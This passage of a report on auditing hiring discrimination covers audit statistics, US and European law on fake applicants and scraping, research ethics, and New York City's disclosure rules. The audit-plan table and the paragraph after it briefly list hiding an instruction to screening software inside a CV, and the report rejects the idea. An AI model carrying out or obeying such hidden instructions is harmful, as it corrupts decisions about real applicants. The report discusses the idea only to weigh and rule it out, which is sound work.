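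Out of 1,000 jobs, 170 would have employers who discriminate. The auditor would catch about 13 of these employers and wrongly accuse no more than one or two of the other 830. By choosing the most informative mix of strong and weak CVs, the auditor could catch about 17. The method would therefore make few false accusations but miss most employers who discriminate.

Accusing every employer whose result is significant at the 1 per cent level would catch more of those that discriminate than a stricter threshold would, but most of the accusations would be wrong. Each of the many employers that do not discriminate has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly accused, while a test based on four applications catches few of those that do.

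These error rates assume that the model is right about this market. Kline and Walters also considered an auditor who trusts only what the data establish and wants to limit the damage in the worst case. With the same costs, that auditor should investigate at a probability threshold of about 18 per cent instead of 80, because the data do not rule out the possibility that most employers discriminate slightly. An 18 per cent probability may justify further tests, but it would hardly justify a public accusation.

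The method also assumes that each employer's decisions are independent once its callback rates are known. In the graduate data, Kline and Walters found no sign that changing the race of the other applicants affected an applicant's chances. But a fixed program may pass or reject ten similar CVs together, and the ten would then provide little more information than one test. This is another reason to vary the quality of the CVs. To apply the method to a probe, an auditor would first have to estimate how reactions to that probe vary across employers.

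### A thousand applications per company

Kline and colleagues tested fewer organisations much more heavily. Starting in 2019, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level vacancies at 108 large American companies. They aimed to test 125 vacancies at each company, all in different counties, and to send each vacancy eight applications, four with White names and four with Black names.

Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. This gap of about two percentage points varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after a correction for chance. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

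The researchers calculated a p-value for each of the 108 companies to test whether it disadvantaged Black applicants. If they flagged every company with a p-value below 0.05, they would flag some by chance. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0005 (0.05 ÷ 108), and only two or three companies would fall below it.

They instead held the false discovery rate to 5 per cent, so that no more than about one flag in twenty should be wrong. To do this, they needed to know how many companies treated the races equally. The p-values of such companies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of discriminating companies are mostly small. The published estimate implies that 19 companies had p-values above 0.55, a range that should contain 45 per cent of the non-discriminating companies. At most about 42 companies (19 ÷ 0.45), or 39 per cent of the total, were therefore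 non-discriminating.

The researchers flagged 23 companies, with p-values up to 0.0257. Out of 42 companies that treated the races equally, about 1.1 would have a p-value that low by luck. That is 4.7 per cent of 23, just within the 5 per cent limit. The number of companies flagged changes with the method:

| Method | Companies flagged at a 5% false discovery rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 23 |
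| P-values from reshuffling the names within pairs | 35 |
| Smoothed estimate of the non-discriminating share | 21 |
| Highest plausible non-discriminating share | 20 |
| Two-sided test, allowing for bias against White applicants | 8 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on testing in only one direction. Kline and colleagues had some reason to test this way, since they found no evidence that any company favoured Black names. Anyone running a new audit should choose the direction before seeing the data.

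The results for sex show why companies can be hard to flag even when they differ widely. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, more than for race. The researchers could flag only one company, a clothing retailer that favoured women. They estimated that up to 83 per cent of companies did not discriminate by sex, so they needed stronger evidence to flag any one of them.

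The estimated gaps at the flagged companies are also likely to be too large. A company is more likely to be flagged if chance has exaggerated its gap, so Kline and colleagues adjusted each estimate towards the pattern across all the companies. This reduced the estimated racial gap at one clothing retailer from 7.3 to 4.5 points.

Even a thousand applications to one company give only an imprecise estimate of its racial gap. Among the 23 flagged companies, the standard error of the gap was typically about two points. With that standard error, an ordinary two-sided test has only about an 18 per cent chance of giving a significant result for a company whose true gap equals the average. Raising this to 80 per cent would take about 7,000 applications, and few companies advertise enough suitable vacancies for that. The experiment therefore does not show that the 85 companies it did not flag have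 no racial gap.

The gaps persisted across rounds. When the researchers used the earlier rounds of applications to predict each company's gap in the last two, the predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the underlying gaps. This makes lasting company practices a more likely source of the differences than a few individual recruiters.

The cause of the differences between companies is less clear. Gaps varied little between the vendors whose software ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences. This is some evidence against vendor-wide racial bias in the software, but not against automation, since software that never uses the applicant's name would produce no racial gap. The researchers also made sure that every applicant passed any personality test or other assessment an employer required, so the experiment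 could not detect bias in how those were scored.

### Clustered tests

Applications to the same employer are not fully independent, so an auditor who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the result. In a simple unpaired design, the required sample is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of applications per employer and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If each employer receives ten applications, all of the same version, and r is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the earlier sample of 3,210 per group rises to about 11,900.

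Sending both versions to each employer removes most of this penalty, because the employer's general generosity cancels out. Some clustering remains if the feature's effect differs between employers. To allow for differences between vacancies, Kline and colleagues calculated one gap for each vacancy and based the company's standard error on how much those gaps varied. So a company with 125 vacancies supplied 125 observations rather than 1,000.

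The right unit to count depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. A thousand applications to 50 customers of one vendor may reveal a lot about that vendor's software, but they are a sample of one for a claim about vendors in general. For a claim about a single company, the tests should cover its different sites, jobs and recruiters. Kline and colleagues applied their formula for the minimum share to vacancies at the 23 flagged companies and found discrimination against Black applicants in at least 20 per cent of them, so the companies' gaps did not come from just a handful of branches.

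### Testing many features

Testing many features raises the same problem as testing many companies. With ten features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.5 per cent for each. This raises A in the sample size formula from 1.96 to 2.81 and increases the required sample by about 70 per cent. Controlling the false discovery rate usually requires a smaller sample and suits an auditor who wants leads to follow up, but an auditor who plans to publish a single accusation needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

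The ordinary formulas also do not fully account for the effects of varying several features at once. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley and colleagues, 2025) provides power calculations for audits with any number of two-valued features and a yes-or-no outcome.

The precision of an estimate also depends on how often each value of the tested characteristic appears. Kline and colleagues found no significant average penalty for listing membership of an LGBTQ club, but fewer than 10 per cent of their CVs listed it, and the standard error was about three times that for race.

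### Stopping early

Stopping an audit as soon as the answer is clear saves money and wastes less of employers' time, but checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false positives. If there is no effect, an auditor who checks after each fifth of the planned sample, using the usual 5 per cent level, has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Using a level of about 1.6 per cent at each of the five checks lowers that chance to 5 per cent.

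Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, lets the auditor check the evidence after every result by comparing how probable the results so far are under two hypotheses. In the earlier paired example, 4 per cent of pairs favoured the first version and 2 per cent the second, so the first version should be favoured in two-thirds of discordant pairs if the effect is real and in half of them if there is no effect.

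The auditor starts with a likelihood ratio of 1. Each discordant pair that favours the first version multiplies it by 4/3 (2/3 ÷ 1/2), and each one that favours the second multiplies it by 2/3 (1/3 ÷ 1/2). For a one-sided 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the auditor stops and reports an effect if the ratio reaches 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), or no effect if it falls to 0.21 (0.20 ÷ 0.95). Ten discordant pairs in a row favouring the first version would be enough to report an effect, and four in a row favouring the second would be enough to report none.

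On average, this test needs about 34 discordant pairs if the effect is real and 23 if there is none, compared with about 54 for a one-sided test with a fixed sample. A single audit can take longer, and the estimated effect tends to be too large if the auditor stops early because of a run of favourable results.

Sequential testing saves fewer applications in hiring audits when employers reply slowly. Kline and colleagues counted contacts for 30 days after each application, and an auditor sending applications at a steady rate will have sent many more before the first results are complete. Sequential testing works better with a chatbot or pricing website that responds immediately.

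When auditing employers, it is often more practical to work in two stages. Kline and Walters suggest using a first round to estimate the pooled distribution, then using that estimate to design the second. The auditor could also send the extra applications only to the employers that looked most suspicious in the first round. Those employers' first-round results will be partly luck, so the auditor should either judge them on the second round alone or combine the rounds with a method that accounts for how the employers were chosen.

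### What a null result means

If an auditor sends 200 applications of each version and the true callback rates are 10 and 8 per cent, the audit has only about 11 per cent power, so it will miss the effect nearly nine times out of ten. If the auditor initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that this effect existed, a non-significant result should lower that probability only to 48 per cent. The same result from an audit with 80 per cent power would lower it to about 17 per cent.

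The auditor should report a confidence interval with the verdict. If 18 of the 200 applications in each group received callbacks, the estimated gap is zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −5.6 to +5.6 points. That interval includes gaps larger than the 3.2 points that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, so the audit has ruled out only very large effects.

A significant result from so small an audit would also be misleading, because the observed gap would have to be at least about 5.6 points to count as significant, nearly three times the true gap. If auditors publish only their significant results, readers will think such effects are much larger than they are.

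If few employers automate, the effect that a test for automation looks for is diluted, and a larger sample helps to detect it. A larger sample does not help if the software does not respond to the probe. The auditor can check for this by testing the same probe on employers known to use the software.

Individual employers can discriminate even when a precise test finds no average difference across the group. Kline and colleagues ruled out an average difference between men and women of more than about 0.6 points, even though some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

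## Legal limits on testers, fake accounts and scraping

An audit that can detect small gaps may need thousands of applications from fictitious people. Before sending them, an auditor has to check whether the testing is a crime, whether it breaches a contract, whether anyone could sue over the findings, and whether research ethics rules allow the deception. In the United States, a fake profile on a job site is unlikely to be a federal crime, but it usually breaks the site's terms, and a fictitious applicant cannot sue.

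### Computer crime in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it a federal crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Congress was targeting hackers, but most websites make access conditional on following their terms of service, which commonly forbid false information. If breaking those terms made access unauthorised, using a fake account on such a site would be a crime.

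Christian Sandvig, who had helped sort platform audits into five designs, sued the government over this in 2016 with three other researchers and a journalism organisation. According to *Sandvig v. Sessions*, an earlier ruling in the case by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he and Karahalios planned to have automated accounts with browsing habits associated with race visit property sites, and to record which homes each account was shown. The court allowed only the free-speech claim of Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the researchers behind the study of Amazon sellers' prices, to proceed. They wanted to post fictitious vacancies on hiring sites, create fictitious job seekers, and see whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked them. They would label every posting and profile as fictitious so that real employers and applicants didn't waste time on them.

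In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that this plan would not violate the CFAA. On his reading, people access a computer without authorisation only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password check that confirms a user's right to the information. Wilson and Mislove would log in with passwords from accounts they had opened themselves, as anyone could. They also would not exceed authorised access by giving false details.

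Judge Bates gave three main reasons for refusing to treat terms of service as a barrier to access. Terms are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give poor warning of criminal liability. Enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". And when a criminal statute is ambiguous, courts should prefer the narrower reading, especially if the broader one might be unconstitutional.

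Judge Bates then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. He also left open whether a cease-and-desist letter withdraws permission to visit a public site, and whether a researcher may use false or borrowed business details to enter a restricted area. Wilson had once borrowed a business's details for use on CareerBuilder, but said the new research would not do so. Judge Bates added that researchers who break a site's terms might still face civil liability. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out that his decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

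In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because a person does so only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. A bad motive for looking at permitted information is not enough. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It warned that the government's broader reading would criminalise embellishing a dating profile, and cited a brief about online civil-rights testing.

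*Van Buren* did not involve fake accounts, and in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies can count too. The security expert Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote confusing because the ruling seemed to him to have addressed exactly that question. The digital-rights group EFF read it as neither adopting nor rejecting either view. The decision therefore supports Judge Bates's reading without fully confirming it.

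Federal prosecutors take much the same position as a matter of policy. Under *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the US Department of Justice's manual, they will not bring charges just because someone created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in breach of the terms. But the department treats a researcher as unauthorised once the site's owner expressly withdraws permission, for instance in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the researcher receives and understands. The policy dates from May 2022 and gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. Prosecutors should also not charge good-faith security research, but the policy defines this as work on security flaws, so an audit for discrimination would probably not qualify.

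Private companies can also sue under the CFAA if they suffer "damage" or "loss". In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said both terms focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files, which a few test accounts are unlikely to cause. Still, EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) warns that the policy does nothing about civil suits or state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the CFAA.

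Appeal courts have since been fairly sceptical of companies' CFAA claims, mostly in preliminary rulings. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found "serious questions" about whether LinkedIn could use the act to stop a company from collecting public profiles, even after sending it a cease-and-desist letter. In August 2026 the same court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose AI agent can shop for its users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim because Perplexity's conduct was not "access" in the sense the act requires. Neither ruling was a final decision on liability, and neither case involved invented people.

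### Why terms of service still bind

A user who opens an account and accepts the terms makes a contract. Breaking it is a civil matter, so the narrow reading of the CFAA is no defence to a claim for breach. In the dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn, for example, hiQ did better on the CFAA claim than on the contract claim.

hiQ sold employers predictions about which staff might leave, based mainly on public LinkedIn profiles that its software collected. It also paid contractors to log in and check people's identities by hand. When LinkedIn restricted the contractors' real accounts, hiQ told them to make fake ones. LinkedIn's user agreement forbade members to "create a false identity".

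In November 2022, Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* that the contractors' fake profiles breached LinkedIn's user agreement, whether or not the contractors had scraped anything. hiQ was liable for the contractors' conduct because it had closely controlled how they logged in. LinkedIn did not need to prove actual harm, since California law allows nominal damages for breach of contract. A university that instructs research assistants or paid workers to open false accounts could be liable in the same way.

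Judge Chen also found that the agreement prohibited hiQ's automated scraping, but left hiQ's liability for it to be decided at trial. LinkedIn might have known about the scraping since 2014, and its employees had attended and spoken at hiQ's conferences, so a jury could decide that LinkedIn had given up its right to object. hiQ could not use this defence for the fake profiles, because nothing suggested that LinkedIn had known about them. Covert testers usually could not use it either, because the platform would not know about their testing.

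The trial never took place. In December 2022 hiQ, by then out of business, accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn or creating fake accounts. It also agreed that LinkedIn "may establish liability" under the CFAA for its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages, which is in tension with Judge Bates's reasoning. But Neuburger (2022) notes in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* that these terms were the parties' concessions and set no precedent.

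Auditors who don't log in are in a stronger legal position. Meta sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, for scraping Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had accounts on both, but said it used them only for advertising. Judge Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no adequate evidence in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024) that the company had scraped while logged in. Meta's terms governed "your use" of its products, and he held that collecting public pages while logged out was not "use", as Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* explains. Meta could still have pursued a separate claim that Bright Data had interfered with its contracts with others, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data*, but it dropped the case the next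 month.

The ruling interpreted one company's terms, and another site's terms may cover visitors who have no account. X lost a similar suit against Bright Data in May 2024 on a ground that may protect scrapers more widely. The judge held that X could not use state contract law to control copying that federal copyright law leaves to others. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, Rub regards the earlier defeats of Meta and X as easier or more unusual cases. None of these rulings helps auditors who use sock puppets, because a sock puppet has to log in to be treated as a particular kind of user.

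In the pending case closest to an audit, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that used scraped data to study hate speech on the platform. X claims that the research broke its terms and cost it millions of dollars. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, saying there could be "no mistaking" that its purpose was to punish criticism, according to Silicon UK's *Judge Dismisses X Lawsuit Against Data-Scraping Firm*. The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

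The institute and other civil-liberties groups argue in that case that a company should not be able to use a contract to avoid the strict requirements of defamation law. A company cannot win defamation damages over true findings, so the groups say it should not recover the same losses by suing over how the critic collected the data. Even if the Ninth Circuit agrees, a company could probably still close the accounts, claim nominal damages and ask for an injunction.

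### Two disputes with Facebook

Recruiting real users avoids false identities, but it may still breach a platform's terms of service. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why each one appeared. In October 2020 Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop, and on 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts and their access to its advertising data.

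Facebook said that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and other information about people who had not installed it or agreed to the collection. It also cited its duties under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Two days later, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook that the order did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The order was therefore a weak justification, though Facebook could still enforce its own terms.

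AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install an add-on that recorded which posts appeared in their Instagram feeds. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing more skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the organisation that the project broke Facebook's ban on automated collection. It also said the project violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the feeds contained posts by people who had not consented.

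AlgorithmWatch said that it deleted such people's data as soon as it reached the server. But it took Facebook's mention of "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue, and in July it closed the project and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said that it had wanted to help the project comply. No court ruled on either side's argument. A small organisation may stop an audit because it cannot afford to defend it in court.

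American case law gives volunteers some protection under the CFAA. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, a federal judge in another of Meta's cases, *BrandTotal* (2022), held that an outsider does not violate the act by hiring an authorised user to extract information. But the volunteers remain bound by their own contracts and may lose accounts they have had for years. An auditor should tell them about these risks before they agree.

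### Who can sue over a test

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a housing tester can have standing even with no intention of renting. Havens Realty had told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no flats available near Richmond, Virginia, but told a White tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell anyone, because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available, so receiving the false information counted as an injury to Coleman.

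The White tester could not sue on this ground because the tester had been told the truth. The organisation that ran the tests could sue if the discrimination had impaired its housing counselling and referral services.

If a leasing chatbot falsely tells a Black tester that nothing is available, the tester suffers the same injury as Coleman. But a rejection based on a hidden score contains no false statement about availability, so the tester would need a different legal claim. Coleman was also a real person who made the enquiry herself, whereas an invented applicant has no legal rights, and it is doubtful that the researcher who wrote the application could claim to be the victim of discrimination.

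The Supreme Court has not overruled *Havens*, but it has since tightened the rules on who can sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it held that plaintiffs must show concrete harm, not just a breach of a statute. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to other businesses could sue for damages over the error. *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) raised the question of whether a disabled woman could sue hotels she did not plan to visit for leaving accessibility information off their websites. The Court dismissed the case as moot because she had dropped her claims. Only Justice Clarence Thomas would have decided the question, and he would have ruled against her.

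Organisations face a clearer restriction since *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the Court held that a group cannot create standing by spending money to investigate or oppose something. The Court called *Havens* "an unusual case", in which the discrimination had directly interfered with the group's counselling service. A fair-housing group that advises renters may therefore still have standing, but a research group that only spent money on the audit probably does not. The safest arrangement is to include a real applicant among the plaintiffs. The Illinois case over housing vouchers began with a real applicant, Elizabeth Richardson, who had wanted the flat.

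Courts have disagreed about whether job testers can sue. In *Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that two Black testers whom an employment agency had turned away could not. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, did not yet allow damages when the tests took place, and the testers had not shown that the agency was likely to discriminate against them again. The court also held that the council could not count the cost of its testing as an injury. The Supreme Court took a similar view thirty years later.

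In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held that job testers can sue under Title VII, because it protects applicants from discrimination whether or not they want the job. The court also held that they could not sue under an older law on the equal right to make contracts, because they never intended to make a contract. *Kyles* predates *TransUnion*, and an employer would certainly argue that the later case has weakened it. Job testers' right to sue is therefore less secure than that of housing testers, whose right to truthful information comes from the wording of the statute.

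### Federal enforcement since 2025

An audit finding may be useful to a regulator even if it cannot support a private lawsuit, but federal agencies have become less interested in some kinds of audit evidence. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group without adequate justification. A correspondence audit that varies only names provides evidence of disparate treatment. An audit showing that software rejects people with employment gaps, a possible proxy for illness, would more naturally support a disparate impact claim.

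In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month, the Associated Press reported. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money that December. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its own rule for housing.

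But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows.

The government also cut money for testing. In February 2025 HUD cancelled 78 grants to fair-housing organisations, many of which use such money to investigate complaints and run paired tests. Four organisations sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts temporarily restored the grants in March. He withdrew his order in April, after the Supreme Court indicated in a dispute over education grants that such claims probably belonged in a different court. Paired testing remained legal, but fewer organisations could afford it.

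### Fake applicants in the EU and the UK

EU law distinguishes computer crime from breach of terms much as Judge Bates did. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish illegal access to information systems where the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble states that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecution. National laws can still differ. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access data without the consent of someone entitled to give it, with no exception for research. It is less clear there than under American policy whether using a false name cancels a website's consent.

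British fraud law is a smaller worry for a careful auditor. The Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false statements only if the person intends to gain money or other property, or to make someone else lose it. A tester who declines every interview seeks no salary, and a recruiter's lost time is not obviously property. Forged identity documents are a separate, much more serious matter.

France has gone furthest to accommodate testers. Since 2006 its Penal Code has made discrimination an offence even if the victim made the request only to prove the discrimination. Elsewhere, applicants who do not want the job may have no claim. In *Kratzer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that equality law does not protect someone who applies only to obtain the status of applicant and claim compensation. The British appeal tribunal had ruled similarly in *Keane v Investigo* (2009) against an accountant who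 applied for junior posts she did not want.

An official equality body may be able to bring a discrimination case without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that a Belgian employer discriminated by saying publicly that it would not hire immigrants, although no rejected applicant had come forward. Whether an organisation can bring such a case depends on national law.

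Data protection law applies to audits in both the EU and the UK. An invented applicant has no data rights, but a recruiter named in a reply does. The auditor needs a legal basis for keeping the recruiter's information, such as a public research task or a legitimate interest, and should delete names that are not needed for the analysis.

The GDPR normally requires researchers to inform people whose data they hold, which is difficult when the person is a recruiter being tested. There is an exception for data obtained from another source if informing people would seriously impair the research. The article on data collected directly from the person has no equivalent exception, and that article arguably covers an emailed reply. An auditor should get legal advice on this before sending any applications, and may be able to avoid much of the problem by storing only the outcome and time of each reply.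 Some researchers can also request platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act, without using false accounts.

### The ethics of deceiving employers

Researchers at American universities usually submit plans for covert audits to an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people. Under federal rules, the board can waive consent if the risk to the people studied is minimal, the waiver does not harm their rights or welfare, and the study would not be practicable without it. Researchers must also tell people about the study afterwards where appropriate. Campaign groups and journalists are generally outside these rules. A board's approval does not excuse breaking a contract or the law.

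The main objection to covert audits is that they take employers' time without permission. Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to large American companies. If recruiters had spent two minutes on each, reviewing them would have taken about 2,800 hours, or 26 hours per company. Employers responded to about 24 per cent, so they tried to contact fictitious applicants roughly 20,000 times. The lost time is small for a company with thousands of vacancies, but a shop with one vacancy might notice eight false applicants.

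Fake applications can also harm real applicants. A recruiter who offers an invented person one of five interviews may not offer that place to anyone else, even if the auditor declines within an hour. If software passes on only the top-scoring applications, a strong test CV may displace a real one before the auditor has any offer to decline. Sending fewer applications to each vacancy reduces this harm, but the auditor may learn less about each employer.

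Messages that seem harmless can still harm the people who receive them. In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University emailed websites under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy law. Some website owners thought the emails were a prelude to legal action, and they worried or paid for legal advice. Princeton's review board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects. The lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised, stopped the study and promised to delete the data. A job application is much less alarming, but an email demanding to know whether software rejected the applicant could have the same effect.

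The argument for deception is that an employer that knows about a test can change its behaviour. Asking for consent can also remove the screening software from the test, as happened in Kessler and colleagues' survey of employers. Employers make hiring decisions under a legal duty not to discriminate, so they have a weaker claim to be left unobserved than people going about their private lives. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), a housing case, an American appeals court called the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination".

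That argument is persuasive only if the audit can detect something. A study with too few applications wastes employers' time, so a review board has good reason to ask for the sample size calculation. The auditor should also explain why the question can't be answered with public records, known customers of a vendor or volunteers. If software rejects an application before anyone opens it, the test takes almost none of the employer's time, but the auditor cannot count on this.

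### One audit plan, step by step

Suppose a university team in Illinois wants to test 200 employers that use the same screening vendor. The team plans to collect vacancies from public pages, then use accounts in invented names to send each employer 12 applications, half of them with a probe. At two minutes each, the 2,400 applications would take up to 80 hours of recruiters' time, or 24 minutes per employer.

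| Step | Criminal risk in the US | Contract risk | Main ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect public vacancies while logged out | Low | Low to moderate, depending on the terms | Load on small websites |
| Open accounts in invented names | Low for ordinary accounts open to anyone | High | Deception without consent |
| Send 12 applications to each employer | Low if the team seeks no money or property | High where applicants certify that their details are true | Recruiters' time and lost interview places |
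| Give a false Social Security number or forged document | High | High | Hard to justify for any audit |
| Hide an instruction to the software in a CV | Uncertain | High | Manipulates the decision and may displace real applicants |
| Continue after a cease-and-desist letter | Much higher than before | High | Exposes students and staff to legal action |
| Add volunteers with real histories | Low | Moderate, because their own accounts are at risk | Informed consent and other people's data |

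The team can remove the worst risks without losing much. Some application forms ask for a Social Security number, and giving a false one with intent to deceive is a federal crime, so the team should abandon any application that requires one. It should also drop the hidden instruction. The CFAA separately punishes sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data. A vendor could argue that text designed to change a score impairs its data. Comparing PDFs with Word documents is a much safer probe, because applicants ordinarily use either format.

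The false accounts are harder to avoid. *Sandvig* and the Justice Department's policy make a federal prosecution over them unlikely, but *Sandvig* does not bind courts in Illinois, and the vendor could sue for breach of contract as LinkedIn did. The university's lawyers should read the vendor's terms, each employer's application form and the terms of the email service that hosts the invented addresses. They should also decide in advance who will respond to a cease-and-desist letter. If a letter arrives during the audit, the team should stop using the accounts until it has taken legal advice. The applications should be sent in random order so that the results collected by then are still a fair sample of those planned.

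Before approving the plan, the review board might ask the team to exclude employers with few staff, send fewer than 12 applications if a pilot shows that fewer would be enough, and decline every invitation within a day. If the team telephones employers, it should not secretly record the calls, because Illinois generally requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

If the audit finds discrimination, the invented applicants cannot sue, and the university probably cannot either. The volunteers might be able to under *Kyles*, which covers Illinois, if they applied in their own names and an employer rejected them unlawfully. Before the first application, the team should decide whether to tell volunteers about such a result and whether to name employers publicly. Naming an employer based on 12 applications would be reckless, so the team should publish only the pattern across all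 200.

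## Disclosure duties and official access compared with covert tests

Covert tests would be far less necessary if organisations had to disclose when software makes their decisions. New York City has required this of some employers since 2023, and European law lets people ask about automated decisions that affect them. These duties mostly rely on the organisation to describe its own decisions accurately, and a covert test is one of the few ways an outsider can check that description.

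### New York City's notices

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 students to look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city. Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the rates may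 differ in shops or warehouses.

These low numbers do not show that employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law does not cover an employer that has software analyse candidates' voices and body language if it gives a couple of other factors equal weight, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one has to disclose it. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see the weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

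Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no notice and cannot tell whether the employer uses a tool. The employer may have no software, or may have decided that its software is not covered. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding an unfavourable audit. It may also send the notice only to applicants. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not have seen those notices, but a field tester would.

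A missing notice is therefore almost no evidence that an employer does not use a covered tool. Suppose that half of the 267 employers used a covered tool and that all 12 notices came from them. About 122 of the 255 employers without a notice would still be using a covered tool, so finding no notice would lower the probability that an employer uses one only from 50 to 48 per cent.

A notice is much better evidence than the absence of one. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. An auditor could send matched applications to that company's vacancies inside and outside the city. If a probe affected the outcome only outside the city, the software would be a likely explanation, although recruiters might also differ between locations.

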